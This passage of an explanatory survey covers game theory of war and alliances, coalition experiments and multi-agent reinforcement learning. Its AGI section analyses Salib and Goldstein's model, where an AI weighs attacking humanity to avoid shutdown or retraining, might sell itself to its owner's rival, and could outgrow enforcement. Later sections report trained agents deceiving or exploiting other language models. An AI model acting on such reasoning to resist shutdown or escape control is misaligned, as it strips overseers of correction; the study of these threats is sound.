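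For 15 rounds the computer decided whether the two potential allies fought together, which they did in ten. In another 15 rounds they voted, and if they disagreed, the computer chose at random. Half the participants played the voting rounds first. Allies who won split the prize equally. To make people think about their vote, Herbst and colleagues charged both potential allies five tokens for forming an alliance in some sessions and for fighting separately in others.

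The theory predicts the same average gain either way, so even this small fee should have decided every vote. The fee did affect the votes, but many participants chose the option that carried it. Excluding the first five rounds to allow for learning, the alliance received 62.6% of votes when fighting separately carried the fee and 49.3% when the alliance did.

People who spent heavily when fighting alone were less likely to vote for an alliance. Herbst and colleagues call them strong players, although they had the same abilities as everyone else and were only more willing to spend. They had good reason to stay out, because allies split any prize equally even when one spent much more than the other. When one partner had voted for the alliance and the other against it, the one who voted against it spent 87.4 tokens on average, compared with 49.6 for the one who voted for it.

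Allies spent far more than the 25 tokens each that the theory predicts. They also spent more when they had voted on the alliance:

| | Alliance imposed by the computer | Alliance after a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending per ally (tokens) | 51.9 | 62.9 |
| Alliance's chance of winning | 47.3% | 48.2% |
| Average payoff (tokens) | 46.8 | 40.4 |

The allies' extra spending brought almost no extra victories, because outsiders also spent more against alliances formed after a vote. The outsiders' increase was about 13 tokens in the main statistical analysis, though a simpler test could not distinguish it from chance. Choosing to fight together made the allies spend more and left them with less money.

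Some of the extra effort came from reluctant members, who seem to have been making up for a partner they expected to hold back. When Herbst and colleagues counted only the voted alliances that both partners had wanted, the increase fell from almost 10 tokens per ally to 4.6. This smaller increase is better evidence that loyalty to a chosen partner leads allies to contribute more.

The experiment tested free-riding but not betrayal, because the rules divided the prize and allies could not attack each other. All players also had the same abilities. Herbst and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Joyce Benenson and others that varied strength, using fictional opponents. Relative power affected which coalitions people formed, and they allied more often with opponents whom the experimenters called "friends".

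In the Munich experiment, voting for an alliance revealed something about a player, and opponents adjusted their spending in response. Konrad and Morath (2018) show in a theoretical model that this gives players a reason to mislead one another when strength is private information. A weak player may stay out of an alliance to look strong and discourage its rivals from fighting hard. A strong player may join one to look weak, so that its rivals relax and it can beat them with little effort.

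## Theory: threats, tribute and attacking first

A strong player can profit from its strength without fighting, by demanding tribute in return for not attacking. Fearon's bargaining model, used earlier for a war between equals, also shows how much a player can gain from such a threat when the sides are unequal.

### What a threat can win

Suppose a prize is worth 1, the stronger side would win a war for it with probability 0.8, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the stronger side and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the weaker. The weaker side prefers peace if it gets more than 0.1. The stronger side prefers peace if it gets more than 0.7, which leaves less than 0.3 for the weaker. Deals that give the weaker side between 0.1 and 0.3 form the bargaining range, and its width, 0.2, is the two sides' combined loss from fighting.

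If the stronger side can make a final offer, it can demand almost 0.9, compared with the 0.7 it would expect from fighting. If the weaker side makes the final offer, the stronger side still gets at least 0.7. So a player that would probably win a war can do better by threatening to fight than by fighting.

A threat of war works only if the player making it would gain by carrying it out. If each side holds 0.5, the stronger side would gain from war, so it can credibly demand between 0.2 and 0.4 in tribute. If the stronger side already holds 0.8, war would leave it worse off on average, so the weaker side can ignore the threat.

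A demand for tribute also implies a promise to leave the payer alone afterwards. Here the stronger side has a reason to keep that promise, because after collecting 0.4 it holds 0.9, and war is worth only 0.7.

The promise is less reliable when the tribute makes the receiver stronger. Suppose the stronger side would win 60% of the time, so war is worth 0.3 to the weaker side. The stronger side demands a fortress that would raise its chance of winning to 90%. With the fortress, it could expect 0.8 from war, so the weaker side could not count on keeping more than 0.2. The weaker side therefore does better to fight at once. Powell (2006) gives Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967 as examples of disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, by contrast, a threatened country could safely give resources away because other countries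 could still stop the receiver.

If the first example also had a third party whose help would lower the stronger side's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5, that help would make war worth 0.4 to each side and move the bargaining range for the weaker side's share from 0.1–0.3 to 0.4–0.6. Without fighting, the third party could sell its support to the weaker side or its neutrality to the stronger side, either of which would be worth 0.3 to the buyer.

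The third party's offer of help must also be credible. If it would lose 0.1 by joining the war, the weaker side could promise it a share of the prize to make up for the loss. They would win only half the time, so the share would have to be more than a fifth. The third party might also fight without a share if it expected to be attacked next.

If the third party instead helps the stronger side and raises its chance of winning to 0.95, war is worth −0.05 to the weaker side. The weaker side would then give up the whole prize rather than fight.

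### Why deals fail

Fearon identifies two main reasons why rational players may fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war. They may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal.

Private information can cause a war. Suppose the stronger side doesn't know whether the weaker side has a secret ally. The weaker side will accept 0.4 if it has the ally and 0.1 if it doesn't. Offering 0.4 guarantees peace and leaves the stronger side with 0.6. Offering 0.1 leaves the stronger side with 0.9 if there is no ally, but if there is an ally, it leads to a war worth 0.4 to the stronger side. If the stronger side thinks the chance of there being no ally is above 40%, the low offer is better on average, even though it risks war. The weaker side can't solve this by announcing that it has an ally, because it would say the same if it had none.

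A commitment problem arises when one side would later have no reason to keep a peaceful deal. An advantage from striking first can create this problem. Suppose two equally strong sides share a prize of 1, and whoever attacks by surprise wins 70% of the time. If attacking also reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.1, each side expects 0.6 from attacking first. No division gives both sides 0.6, so at least one always has a reason to break the peace. If surprise raised the chance of winning only to 55%, each side would expect 0.45 from attacking first, so neither would have a reason to break an even split.

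Fearon also thought that a prize nobody can divide might leave no bargaining range. Powell argues that the range still exists, because the sides could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the result and fight anyway, which is again a commitment problem.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

A player that expects to become weaker may attack even if its rival wants peace. Suppose there are four rounds with a prize of 1 in each, and the winner of a war takes all the remaining prizes. One player has a 0.5 chance of winning now, but its chance will fall to 0.1 after the first round. A war lowers each side's total payoff by 0.1. The declining player's expected payoff from fighting now is 4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.9.

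The rival can try to prevent the attack by giving the declining player the whole first prize. But from the second round, the rival could fight for the other three prizes and expect 3 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 2.6, so it would leave the declining player at most 3 − 2.6 = 0.4 of them. The rival can therefore credibly offer at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 in total. The declining player attacks because it expects to get more than that by fighting now.

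War is worth 1.9 to each side, while an even split of the four prizes would give each 2. In the first round the rival would promise that split, but it would have no reason to keep the promise in the second.

Powell's analysis attributes this problem to large, rapid shifts in power. If the declining player's chance fell to 0.1 gradually, with 0.4 in the second round and 0.25 in the third, the rival could credibly leave that player up to 1.3 of the last three prizes. The best offer would then be 2.3, so a deal would be possible.

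A third party can also slow the decline. If the third party would keep the declining player's chance at 0.3 from the second round on, the rival could credibly offer 2 in total, just enough to prevent the attack. But if a player's current strength depends on an ally that is about to leave, that player has a reason to attack before the ally leaves.

Fearon later raised a difficulty for this kind of explanation in *Fighting rather than bargaining*. Distrust can explain why the Allies in the Second World War made no serious offers and, from January 1943, demanded unconditional surrender. But long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements. If a side fights on for years because it cannot trust any deal, a theory also has to explain why it eventually accepts one.

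### Two models of order based on force

In Fearon's model, war brings losses to both sides and its result is uncertain. Economists have also studied models in which the stronger side always succeeds in taking what it wants and loses nothing by doing so, and have asked who ends up owning what.

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) presents a model designed to mirror a market. People in a market trade when both sides gain, but players in the jungle can take goods from anyone weaker. The jungle is in equilibrium when no player could do better by taking something from a weaker one.

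Suppose there are ten sacks of grain and each of three players can use at most six. The strongest takes six, the middle player takes four and the weakest gets nothing. This result is efficient in the economist's sense, however unfair, because nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Piccione and Rubinstein show that several standard results about competitive markets also hold in their jungle model.

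Their model has only one equilibrium, in which the strongest player gets its best possible bundle, the second strongest gets the best of what remains, and so on. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, show that slightly different assumptions about what players want and can consume allow other equilibria. They trace this to the rule that a player can take from only one weaker player at a time. For example, the strongest player may want a machine only if it also has the fuel. If one weaker player holds the machine and another holds the fuel, the strongest player gains nothing by robbing just one of them.

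Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, point out that the power that determines who gets what can come from seniority, rhetoric or charm as well as violence. The jungle model has no alliances, so two weaker players can never stop a stronger one.

*Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) allows alliances. Any coalition can rob a less powerful one, and as before, the robbers always succeed and lose nothing. Power can depend on wealth, so each robbery may change who can rob whom next.

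In a simple model, three players share a total wealth of 1, and a coalition's power equals its wealth. An equal division does not last, because any two players can rob the third and end up with 1/2 each. Neither of them can then rob the other. A division of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 can also last. The richest player is strong enough to rob one of the poorer players if the other stays out, but it would then be able to rob the other as well. If the two poorer players foresee this and defend each other, their combined power equals the richest player's, so it cannot rob them.

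Jordan looks for what game theorists call a stable set of divisions. No coalition is both able and willing to move from one division in the set to another. From any division outside the set, some coalition is able and willing to move to one inside. He proves that every stable set is finite. In the three-player example, the stable set consists of the divisions in which one player owns everything, two own half each, or one owns half and the others a quarter each.

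This order is fragile. If one of the poorer players loses a little of its quarter in a bad harvest, the richest player becomes stronger than the other two together and can take everything. Jordan's *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) extends the model to players who also produce wealth, and finds that the balance of power is usually too delicate to support every efficient division. A broader solution, which he calls the legitimate set, can support every efficient division for many ways of measuring power.

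There may also be no stable set when some players add more to a coalition's power than others. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* shows that a three-player game of this kind has either one stable set or none.

### When AI systems would fight

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could match or exceed people at most kinds of work. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask when technical research could make conflict between such systems less likely. The research would make little difference if capable systems would avoid damaging fights anyway.

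In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if there is another outcome that everyone involved would have preferred. The war over a prize of 1 is costly in this sense, because both sides would have preferred a deal that gave the weaker side 0.2. Clifton argues that AGIs might not avoid even costly conflicts. The examples of the secret ally and the declining player support this, since the players in them fight without making a mistake. Greater intelligence would help AGIs avoid such conflicts only if it also let them verify each other's strength or bind themselves to a deal.

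Clifton also argues that a conflict may harm people but not the AGIs. Two systems might fight over a data centre and destroy a nearby town. If neither system values the town, its destruction would not make them more willing to settle.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models conflict between humans and AGIs whose goals differ from ours. It focuses on moderately powerful systems that people can't reliably control but that would take a serious risk by fighting humanity. Each side chooses whether to attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals. For the AI, it means any action that would stop humans from pursuing their own goals.

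| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. In an earlier draft of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein wrote that humans and AIs "will be trapped" in such a dilemma. The published version says only that this is likely, and accepts that other payoffs could produce a different game.

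Threatening punishment does not help, because an AI that already expects humans to destroy it has little more to lose. A right not to be shut down might help a little. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it better, so the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to attacking, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone.

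But this peace depends on the exact numbers. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up 1,000 to make the AI willing to obey. They would have 2,999 left, less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it.

The AI also has reason to doubt that humans would keep respecting a right that disadvantages them. And if the AI is becoming more powerful, humans are the declining player and have a reason to attack early. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a growing Athens.

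### Trade as a remedy

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them. An AGI could then, for example, develop a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals. A contract between humans and AGIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because a side that broke it and won could leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, and both sides gain from each one.

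In the model, each trade gives each side 3, while a one-sided attack gives the attacker 5,000. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. Trading is then the better choice for a player that expects the other to keep trading.

A player that expects an attack should still attack first, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Game theorists call such a game a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade is nevertheless the rational choice, partly because it is risk-dominant, which here means that trading is better than attacking for a player that thinks the other is equally likely to do either.

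Their figures support this only if trade can continue long enough. Against such an opponent, attacking is worth (1,000 + 5,000) / 2 = 3,000 on average, while trading is worth half its total value. Trade must therefore be worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 trades. They call trade the only risk-dominant equilibrium in the smaller three-round example in their appendix, but trading and attacking tie on this test there.

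The more valuable trade is, the less the players need to trust each other:

| Total value of trade to each side | How sure a player must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 30,000 | 4% |

The model also ignores that players may value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including this would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if the players are too impatient, no number of trades is enough. The same is true if trade might break down. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a breakdown after every trade, the players can expect 1,000 trades, worth only 3,000 to each side.

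Another assumption is that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it earned from trade beforehand. If it also kept those earnings, past trade would give it no reason not to attack. It would hold back only while it expected at least 1,667 more trades, so a known final round would undermine cooperation, as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Still, trade can avert some preventive wars. In the four-round example, suppose trade gives each player an extra 0.1 per round and war would end it. The declining player would gain 0.4 from trade over the four rounds. Its rival could also credibly leave it 0.7 of the later prizes instead of 0.4, because the rival would lose 0.3 in trade by going to war. Peace could therefore be worth up to 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.1 to the declining player, more than the 1.9 from attacking.

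This works only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI better than people at every task might still pay them to do less valuable work so that it could spend its own time on more valuable work. But if the AI were short of energy and people needed that energy to survive, keeping them alive might take more energy than their work was worth.

The AI could also use its earnings to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make its rights conditional on not using its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. They would also deny it broad privacy rights, because the two sides are less likely to reach a deal if they can't judge each other's strength.

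### Are two players enough?

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* questions the starting assumption of such models, arguing that power-seeking agents with conflicting goals usually end up helping, avoiding or ignoring one another. It gives examples from nature, but today's species are the ones their rivals did not wipe out, so these examples may make coexistence look more common than it is.

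The model also treats all humans as one player and all AGIs as another. Salib and Goldstein defend this for AGIs by arguing that copies of one system with identical goals could act together, and that the first AGI might discourage investment in others. The assumption is harder to defend for humans, because a company that shuts down its AI gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

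Bystanders also affect what the AI would do. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that attacked only the company's chief executive would face reprisals from many other people, which gives it a reason to disempower humanity as a whole. But they suggest that an AI might instead offer itself to a competitor of its owner in exchange for resources or some freedom, in which case some humans would be its allies.

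One way to refine the model is to replace humanity with a particular company or government. An AI that relies on a company's computers and engineers would gain less by destroying that company. If a one-sided attack were worth less than 3,000 to the AI, it would prefer peace with a company it expected to be peaceful. Attacking could become more attractive again as the AI became able to run and repair its own hardware.

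A third player can make attacking less profitable than peace. Suppose a second AI stays out of the fight and then has an even chance of defeating the weakened winner and taking everything. A one-sided attack is then worth 2,500 to the first AI instead of 5,000, which is less than the 3,000 it gets from peace. If the two AIs attack together and split the 5,000, each also gets 2,500. Their alliance is worthwhile only if it makes the attack more profitable, and it is safe only if it is self-enforcing.

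More players can also make peace harder. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to humans, so they need to be at least 50% sure that nobody will attack. If each AI independently has an 80% chance of being peaceful, the chance that all of them are peaceful is 80% with one AI and 64% with two, which is high enough, but only 41% with four.

The proposed remedy depends on a third party, because contracts need a court that can make either side pay. If the AI became stronger than everyone who would help enforce the court's decisions, no one could force it to keep its contracts.

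## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

The players in these models know the payoffs and reason about what their rivals will do, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning starts with no such knowledge. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to favour those that brought more reward. In one common method, the agent keeps an estimate of the total reward each action will lead to. If its estimate for an action was 2, and the reward it receives plus its estimate for the rest of the game comes to 3, it raises the first estimate part of the way towards 3.

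Independent learners each learn from their own reward and treat the other agents as part of their surroundings. If a rival starts firing back, an agent learns only that some of its actions have become less rewarding, not that its own attacks taught the rival to fire. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that this makes learning harder because the best strategy for each agent changes whenever another agent changes its strategy.

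### Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind trained pairs of agents that each learned independently. In their Gathering game, two players move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a fixed time. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition while the rival is gone.

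Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed a rival, then measured how often the agents fired after training them for 40 million steps. Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or removals were long. These differences appeared early in training, and when an agent's rate of fire changed later, it almost always rose.

The earlier comparison between attack and peace would predict this. An attack is more valuable when it removes the rival for longer, because the attacker has the apples to itself for longer. It is less valuable when apples are abundant, because an agent that can't collect apples as fast as they grow gains nothing from removing its rival.

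Leibo and colleagues took peaceful agents trained where apples were plentiful and aggressive agents trained where apples were scarce, and matched them against each other to find out what kind of game they were in. When the average scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Agents had two motives for aggression: greed, because they could remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples, and fear, because they risked being the peaceful one themselves. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

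Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents instead of the game. Agents with larger neural networks fired more in Gathering, but the result was the opposite in Wolfpack, a second game in the same experiments. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* reported both results, and described agents as growing more hostile in Gathering as their computing power increased. Because the results differed, the Gathering result alone doesn't show that smarter agents are generally more aggressive.

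In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Wolves with larger networks hunted alone less often. This table shows how three changes to the agents affected the two games:

| Change to the agents | Attacks in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More | Less |
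| More weight on future rewards | More | More |
| More stored experience to learn from | Less | Less |

Leibo and colleagues attribute the effect of network size to the difficulty of each skill. In Gathering, attacking is harder because the agent has to aim at a moving rival, whereas it can collect apples while mostly ignoring the rival. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder because the wolves have to coordinate their movements. In both games, a larger network helped the agents learn the harder skill. So agents with small networks may play peacefully in Gathering only because they never learned to aim.

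In the game Gathering, patient agents attacked more because the reward for removing a rival comes later, when the attacker collects the extra apples. Even patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, patience can support cooperation.

Gathering leaves out much of what matters in a conflict among several players. No bystander can help the victim or attack a weakened winner. A removed player always returns, so an agent can learn to rob its rival repeatedly but not to conquer it.

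### When two of three players should cooperate

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, by Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, adds a third player. An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma between two players in a larger zero-sum game when the strategies of all the other players are fixed.

In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, the two players' payoffs must satisfy *R* > *P* and *R* > *S*, along with greed (*T* > *R*), fear (*P* > *S*) or both. The dilemma is strict if 2*R* > *T* + *S*, which means the pair does better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

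Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random games to see how common alliance dilemmas are. Each game had three players with two possible moves each, treated all players alike and divided one point among them. For each game, they tried 11 fixed strategies for one player, ranging from always making one move to always making the other, and checked whether the remaining two faced a social dilemma. They found an alliance dilemma in 54% of the games, and 12% of those games had a strict one.

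A game counted toward the 54% if even one of the 11 strategies produced a dilemma, so players would face a dilemma less than 54% of the time. Dilemmas were more common when the fixed player was more predictable.

Matching, one of these games, has the same rule as the coin game described earlier. A player who differs from the other two loses, and those two share the point. Suppose the third player always shows heads. The other two should both show tails, which gives them half a point each. But a player who shows tails alone gets nothing, so heads is the safer choice for each of them. Independent learners settled on heads from almost every starting point and got a third of a point each.

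Hughes and colleagues' game Odd One Out reverses the rule, so that a player who differs from the other two wins the whole point. If the third player always shows heads, two allies who also show heads get a third of the point each. Either ally could win the whole point by switching to tails alone, but if both switch, the third player wins it.

The two learners ended up with no points. They could have averaged 3/8 each by independently showing heads three-quarters of the time, or 1/2 each by taking turns to show tails. The third player won every time by repeating the same move.

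### The Gifting game

Alliances may also take several moves to build. In the Gifting game, three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. The game ends after 15 turns, when nobody has any chips of their own colour left. Whoever holds the most chips wins one point, and players who tie for first place share it.

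If everyone always discards, all three finish with no chips and get a third of a point each. Two players who exchange all their chips finish with five each and get half a point, while the third gets nothing. But each needs the other to return its gifts. If the first player has given all five of its chips and the second has given four in return, the second can discard its last chip, win alone by five chips to four, and double its reward. A first player who expects this should not give its last chip, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier exchange. Always discarding is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

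In ten training runs, three independent learners gave some chips away at first, when their moves were mostly random, but stopped giving any as they learned.

Hughes and colleagues then replaced one learner with a program that copied whatever the other player did. The remaining learner began to give because the program always returned the gift, and the two shared the win. The learning method could therefore find an alliance with a reliable partner, but two learners didn't form one on their own.

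The third player lost its share as a result. At first it learned to discard, but eventually nothing it did affected its reward, and its moves became random. An experimenter who measures cooperation by counting gifts could easily miss what happened to the third player, because more gifts meant a better result for the pair and a worse one for the outsider. Players could not take each other's chips, so the pair defeated the third player without attacking it.

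### Contracts between learners

Experimenters can also enforce agreements between agents instead of supplying a cooperative partner. Hughes and colleagues let each agent propose a contract naming a partner, the move it wanted from that partner and the move it promised in return. When two agents proposed the same contract, the game forced both to carry it out. The agents still had to learn which contracts to offer and whom to offer them to.

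When two of the three agents could sign contracts, those two consistently formed an alliance and shared the win, and the third again got nothing. When all three could sign contracts, they competed for partners. As training went on, they discarded fewer chips and signed more contracts, and agents that signed more contracts generally ended a game with more chips.

Hughes and colleagues compare the flow of chips to a country's gross domestic product (GDP), but warn against reading much into a toy model. The comparison is also limited because the prize is always one point, so although the contracts increase trade in chips, everything the allies gain comes from the player they exclude.

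In a second version, the game did not force agents to keep their contracts. An agent had six time steps to make the promised move and lost a point if it failed. This penalty outweighed the gain from cheating, which was at most half a point for turning a shared win into an outright one. But agents could avoid the penalty by never signing contracts. Early in training, when their moves were random, they often broke contracts and would have learned to stop signing before they learned to keep their promises. Hughes and colleagues therefore made them propose randomly chosen contracts part of the time.

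With this help, the agents first signed contracts to discard and later discovered contracts to give. Two-player alliances formed again, although the agents gave less than when contracts were binding. Hughes and colleagues think they gave less because agents sometimes broke their contracts, which left some of the original greed and fear in place. They leave open how contracts could arise if nobody builds enforcement into the game.

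*CoopEval* (2026) tests language-model agents with a contract based on payments. Each player proposes a payment or charge for every possible move, and the players then choose which proposals to approve. For example, suppose a player who defects in a prisoner's dilemma with *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0 must pay three points to the other player. Cooperating is then always better, because it earns 3 whatever the other player does, while defecting earns 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. With more than two players, the charge is divided equally among all the others, so it doesn't favour an ally over an outsider.

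### Language models trained in social dilemmas

The agents in these games began with random behaviour. A large language model has already learned from human writing, including much about fairness and trust, so it might keep cooperating where a small network would not. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving several open models further training with reinforcement learning. Two copies of a model played each other, and each copy learned only from its own score.

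One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs just given. The moves had the neutral names A and B so that a model could not simply recognise the game. In each round of another game, Trust-and-Split, each of two players held a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand valued each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other valued each at 1. The players exchanged messages, and then each proposed how many coins to take.

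If both players ask for all ten coins, they get five each. This gives one player 50 points and the other 5, an average of 27.5. If they let whoever values the coins more take them all, they average 50. The roles change from round to round, so both gain from this in the long run, but the player who values the coins less has to give them up now and trust the other to do the same later.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they at first cooperated more than purely greedy players would, but lost this extra cooperation during training. In Trust-and-Split, they often told each other truthfully which hands they held but still asked for all the coins.

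### How Advantage Alignment works

Piche and colleagues then tried a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes the signal an agent learns from. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the agent expected from that position. An ordinary learner makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the other player:

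own advantage now + *β* × *H* × the other player's advantage now

Here *H* adds up the agent's own earlier advantages, with more weight on recent ones, and *β* sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose *β* is 0.5 and cooperating now would lower the agent's payoff by 1 and raise the other player's by 3. If things have recently gone well for the agent and *H* is 2, the signal is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so training makes cooperation more likely. If things have gone badly and *H* is −2, the signal is −1 + 0.5 × (−2) × 3 = −4, so training makes cooperation less likely. Over many games, the agent learns to help a partner when the agent itself has been doing well and to stop helping when it has been doing badly.

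Advantage Alignment comes from research on opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to influence how other agents learn. An earlier method, LOLA (2018), gave each agent a model of its opponent's learning. LOLA's inventors were surprised when agents discovered tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and defecting only after the other player has defected. LOLA requires too much computation for large language models, while Advantage Alignment needs only the modified signal.

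In the prisoner's dilemma, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters trained in this way averaged 2.96 points per round against itself, compared with 3 for full cooperation. Without the added term, it averaged 1, the score for constant defection. The Trust-and-Split table shows how the same model treated different partners. "Cooperators" are models trained to maximise the two players' combined score, and "greedy" models learned only from their own score.

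| First player | Second player | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Unconditional cooperators do very well together and badly against a greedy opponent. Models trained with Advantage Alignment lose only a little to a greedy opponent, but they also exploit unconditional cooperators, which never retaliate and so give them less reason to hold back. In a game where the players split several kinds of item without talking, the Advantage Alignment models reached about 86% of the best possible combined score with each other and outscored an unconditional cooperator by 134 to 102.7.

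Piche and colleagues also trained new models to exploit fixed opponents. A greedy learner found ways to beat GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model set to use little reasoning. In some rounds, the learner claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. A single training run against the small model GPT-5 nano produced a similar result. Against a fixed model trained with Advantage Alignment, the new learner did best by cooperating.

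The averages make these results look more reliable than they are. Two of the eight training runs for Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, and a model from another family, Olmo 3, began producing malformed text in all three of its runs. Advantage Alignment also requires access to the other player's rewards during training. A laboratory can provide this when it owns both agents, but a competitor has no reason to share its agent's rewards.

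### Influence can also serve exploitation

Newer methods try to produce the same reciprocity without access to the other player's rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained agents against a wide range of partners, using networks that read the history of a game and can adapt to a partner during the game. This made the agents open to extortion, because a partner could reward them for giving more and punish them for giving less. When two such agents met, each put this pressure on the other, and they learned to cooperate.

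*In Trust We Survive* (2026) makes a simpler change by giving each agent a level of trust. An agent acts more moderately when its trust is high and more defensively when its trust is low, but still receives only its own rewards. In three test games, these agents had fewer conflicts over shared resources than other learners and scored as well or better.

But an agent that can influence how its partner learns may use that influence to exploit the partner. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes a learned rule called DUOS that makes an ordinary independent learner more cooperative and then exploits it. When DUOS plays a copy of itself, it reciprocates cooperation. An experimenter who saw only those games would take DUOS for a dependable partner, which is one reason to test agents against varied opponents. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) similarly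 trains one language model to steer another's learning, towards cooperation in some games and for its own advantage in others.

These methods have a further problem with three players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of Advantage Alignment for any number of agents, which multiplies *H* by the sum of the other players' advantages. If one of an agent's two neighbours has robbed it, so that *H* is negative, the added term discourages actions that help either neighbour, including the one that did not rob it.

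When the total reward is fixed, as in Gifting, the term also gives an agent no reason to choose an ally, because helping one player at the other's expense leaves their combined advantage unchanged. The agent would have to learn whom to trust and whom to punish from its own reward alone, which independent learners failed to do in Gifting.

### Attacks among more than two learners

Groups of learners can develop lasting patterns of who gives way to whom. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports on 300 populations of six agents in a game called Chicken Coop. In Chicken, a player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. Each population settled into a dominance hierarchy.

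Six agents can form 32,768 hierarchies, and about 98% of them contain a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, of which only 17 had a cycle. The agents therefore formed top-to-bottom rankings far more often than chance would explain. Most of the rankings appeared in only one population, which suggests that an agent's place depended more on how training happened to go than on the rules. A ranking shows who gives way to whom, but not whether two low-ranking agents would unite against the one at the top.

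The reward can determine whether agents have any reason to attack. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a game in which four harvesters compete for apples and can zap one another. In one reward scheme, an agent gets a point for its first apple and nothing for later ones. An agent that is zapped loses a point, and its point for the apple is canceled.

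In Gathering, an agent could earn more while its rival was away. Here an agent needs only one apple, so it has little reason to attack out of greed, but it may still attack out of fear that another harvester will zap it first. Peaceful behavior by agents trained under this scheme would therefore be weak evidence of how they would behave if more apples meant more points.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents can reach top-level play in Generals.io, a strategy game about conquering territory, by playing only against the current version of themselves. The agents are rewarded only for the final result, so they have to learn for themselves which attacks lead to victory.

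The simulator for Generals.io includes a free-for-all mode as well as duels and team games. In a free-for-all, players could both attack one another and benefit from one another's attacks, a combination that neither Gathering nor Gifting can test. Agents would have to learn when to spare a rival because of a common enemy, as agents trained for the board game Diplomacy must.

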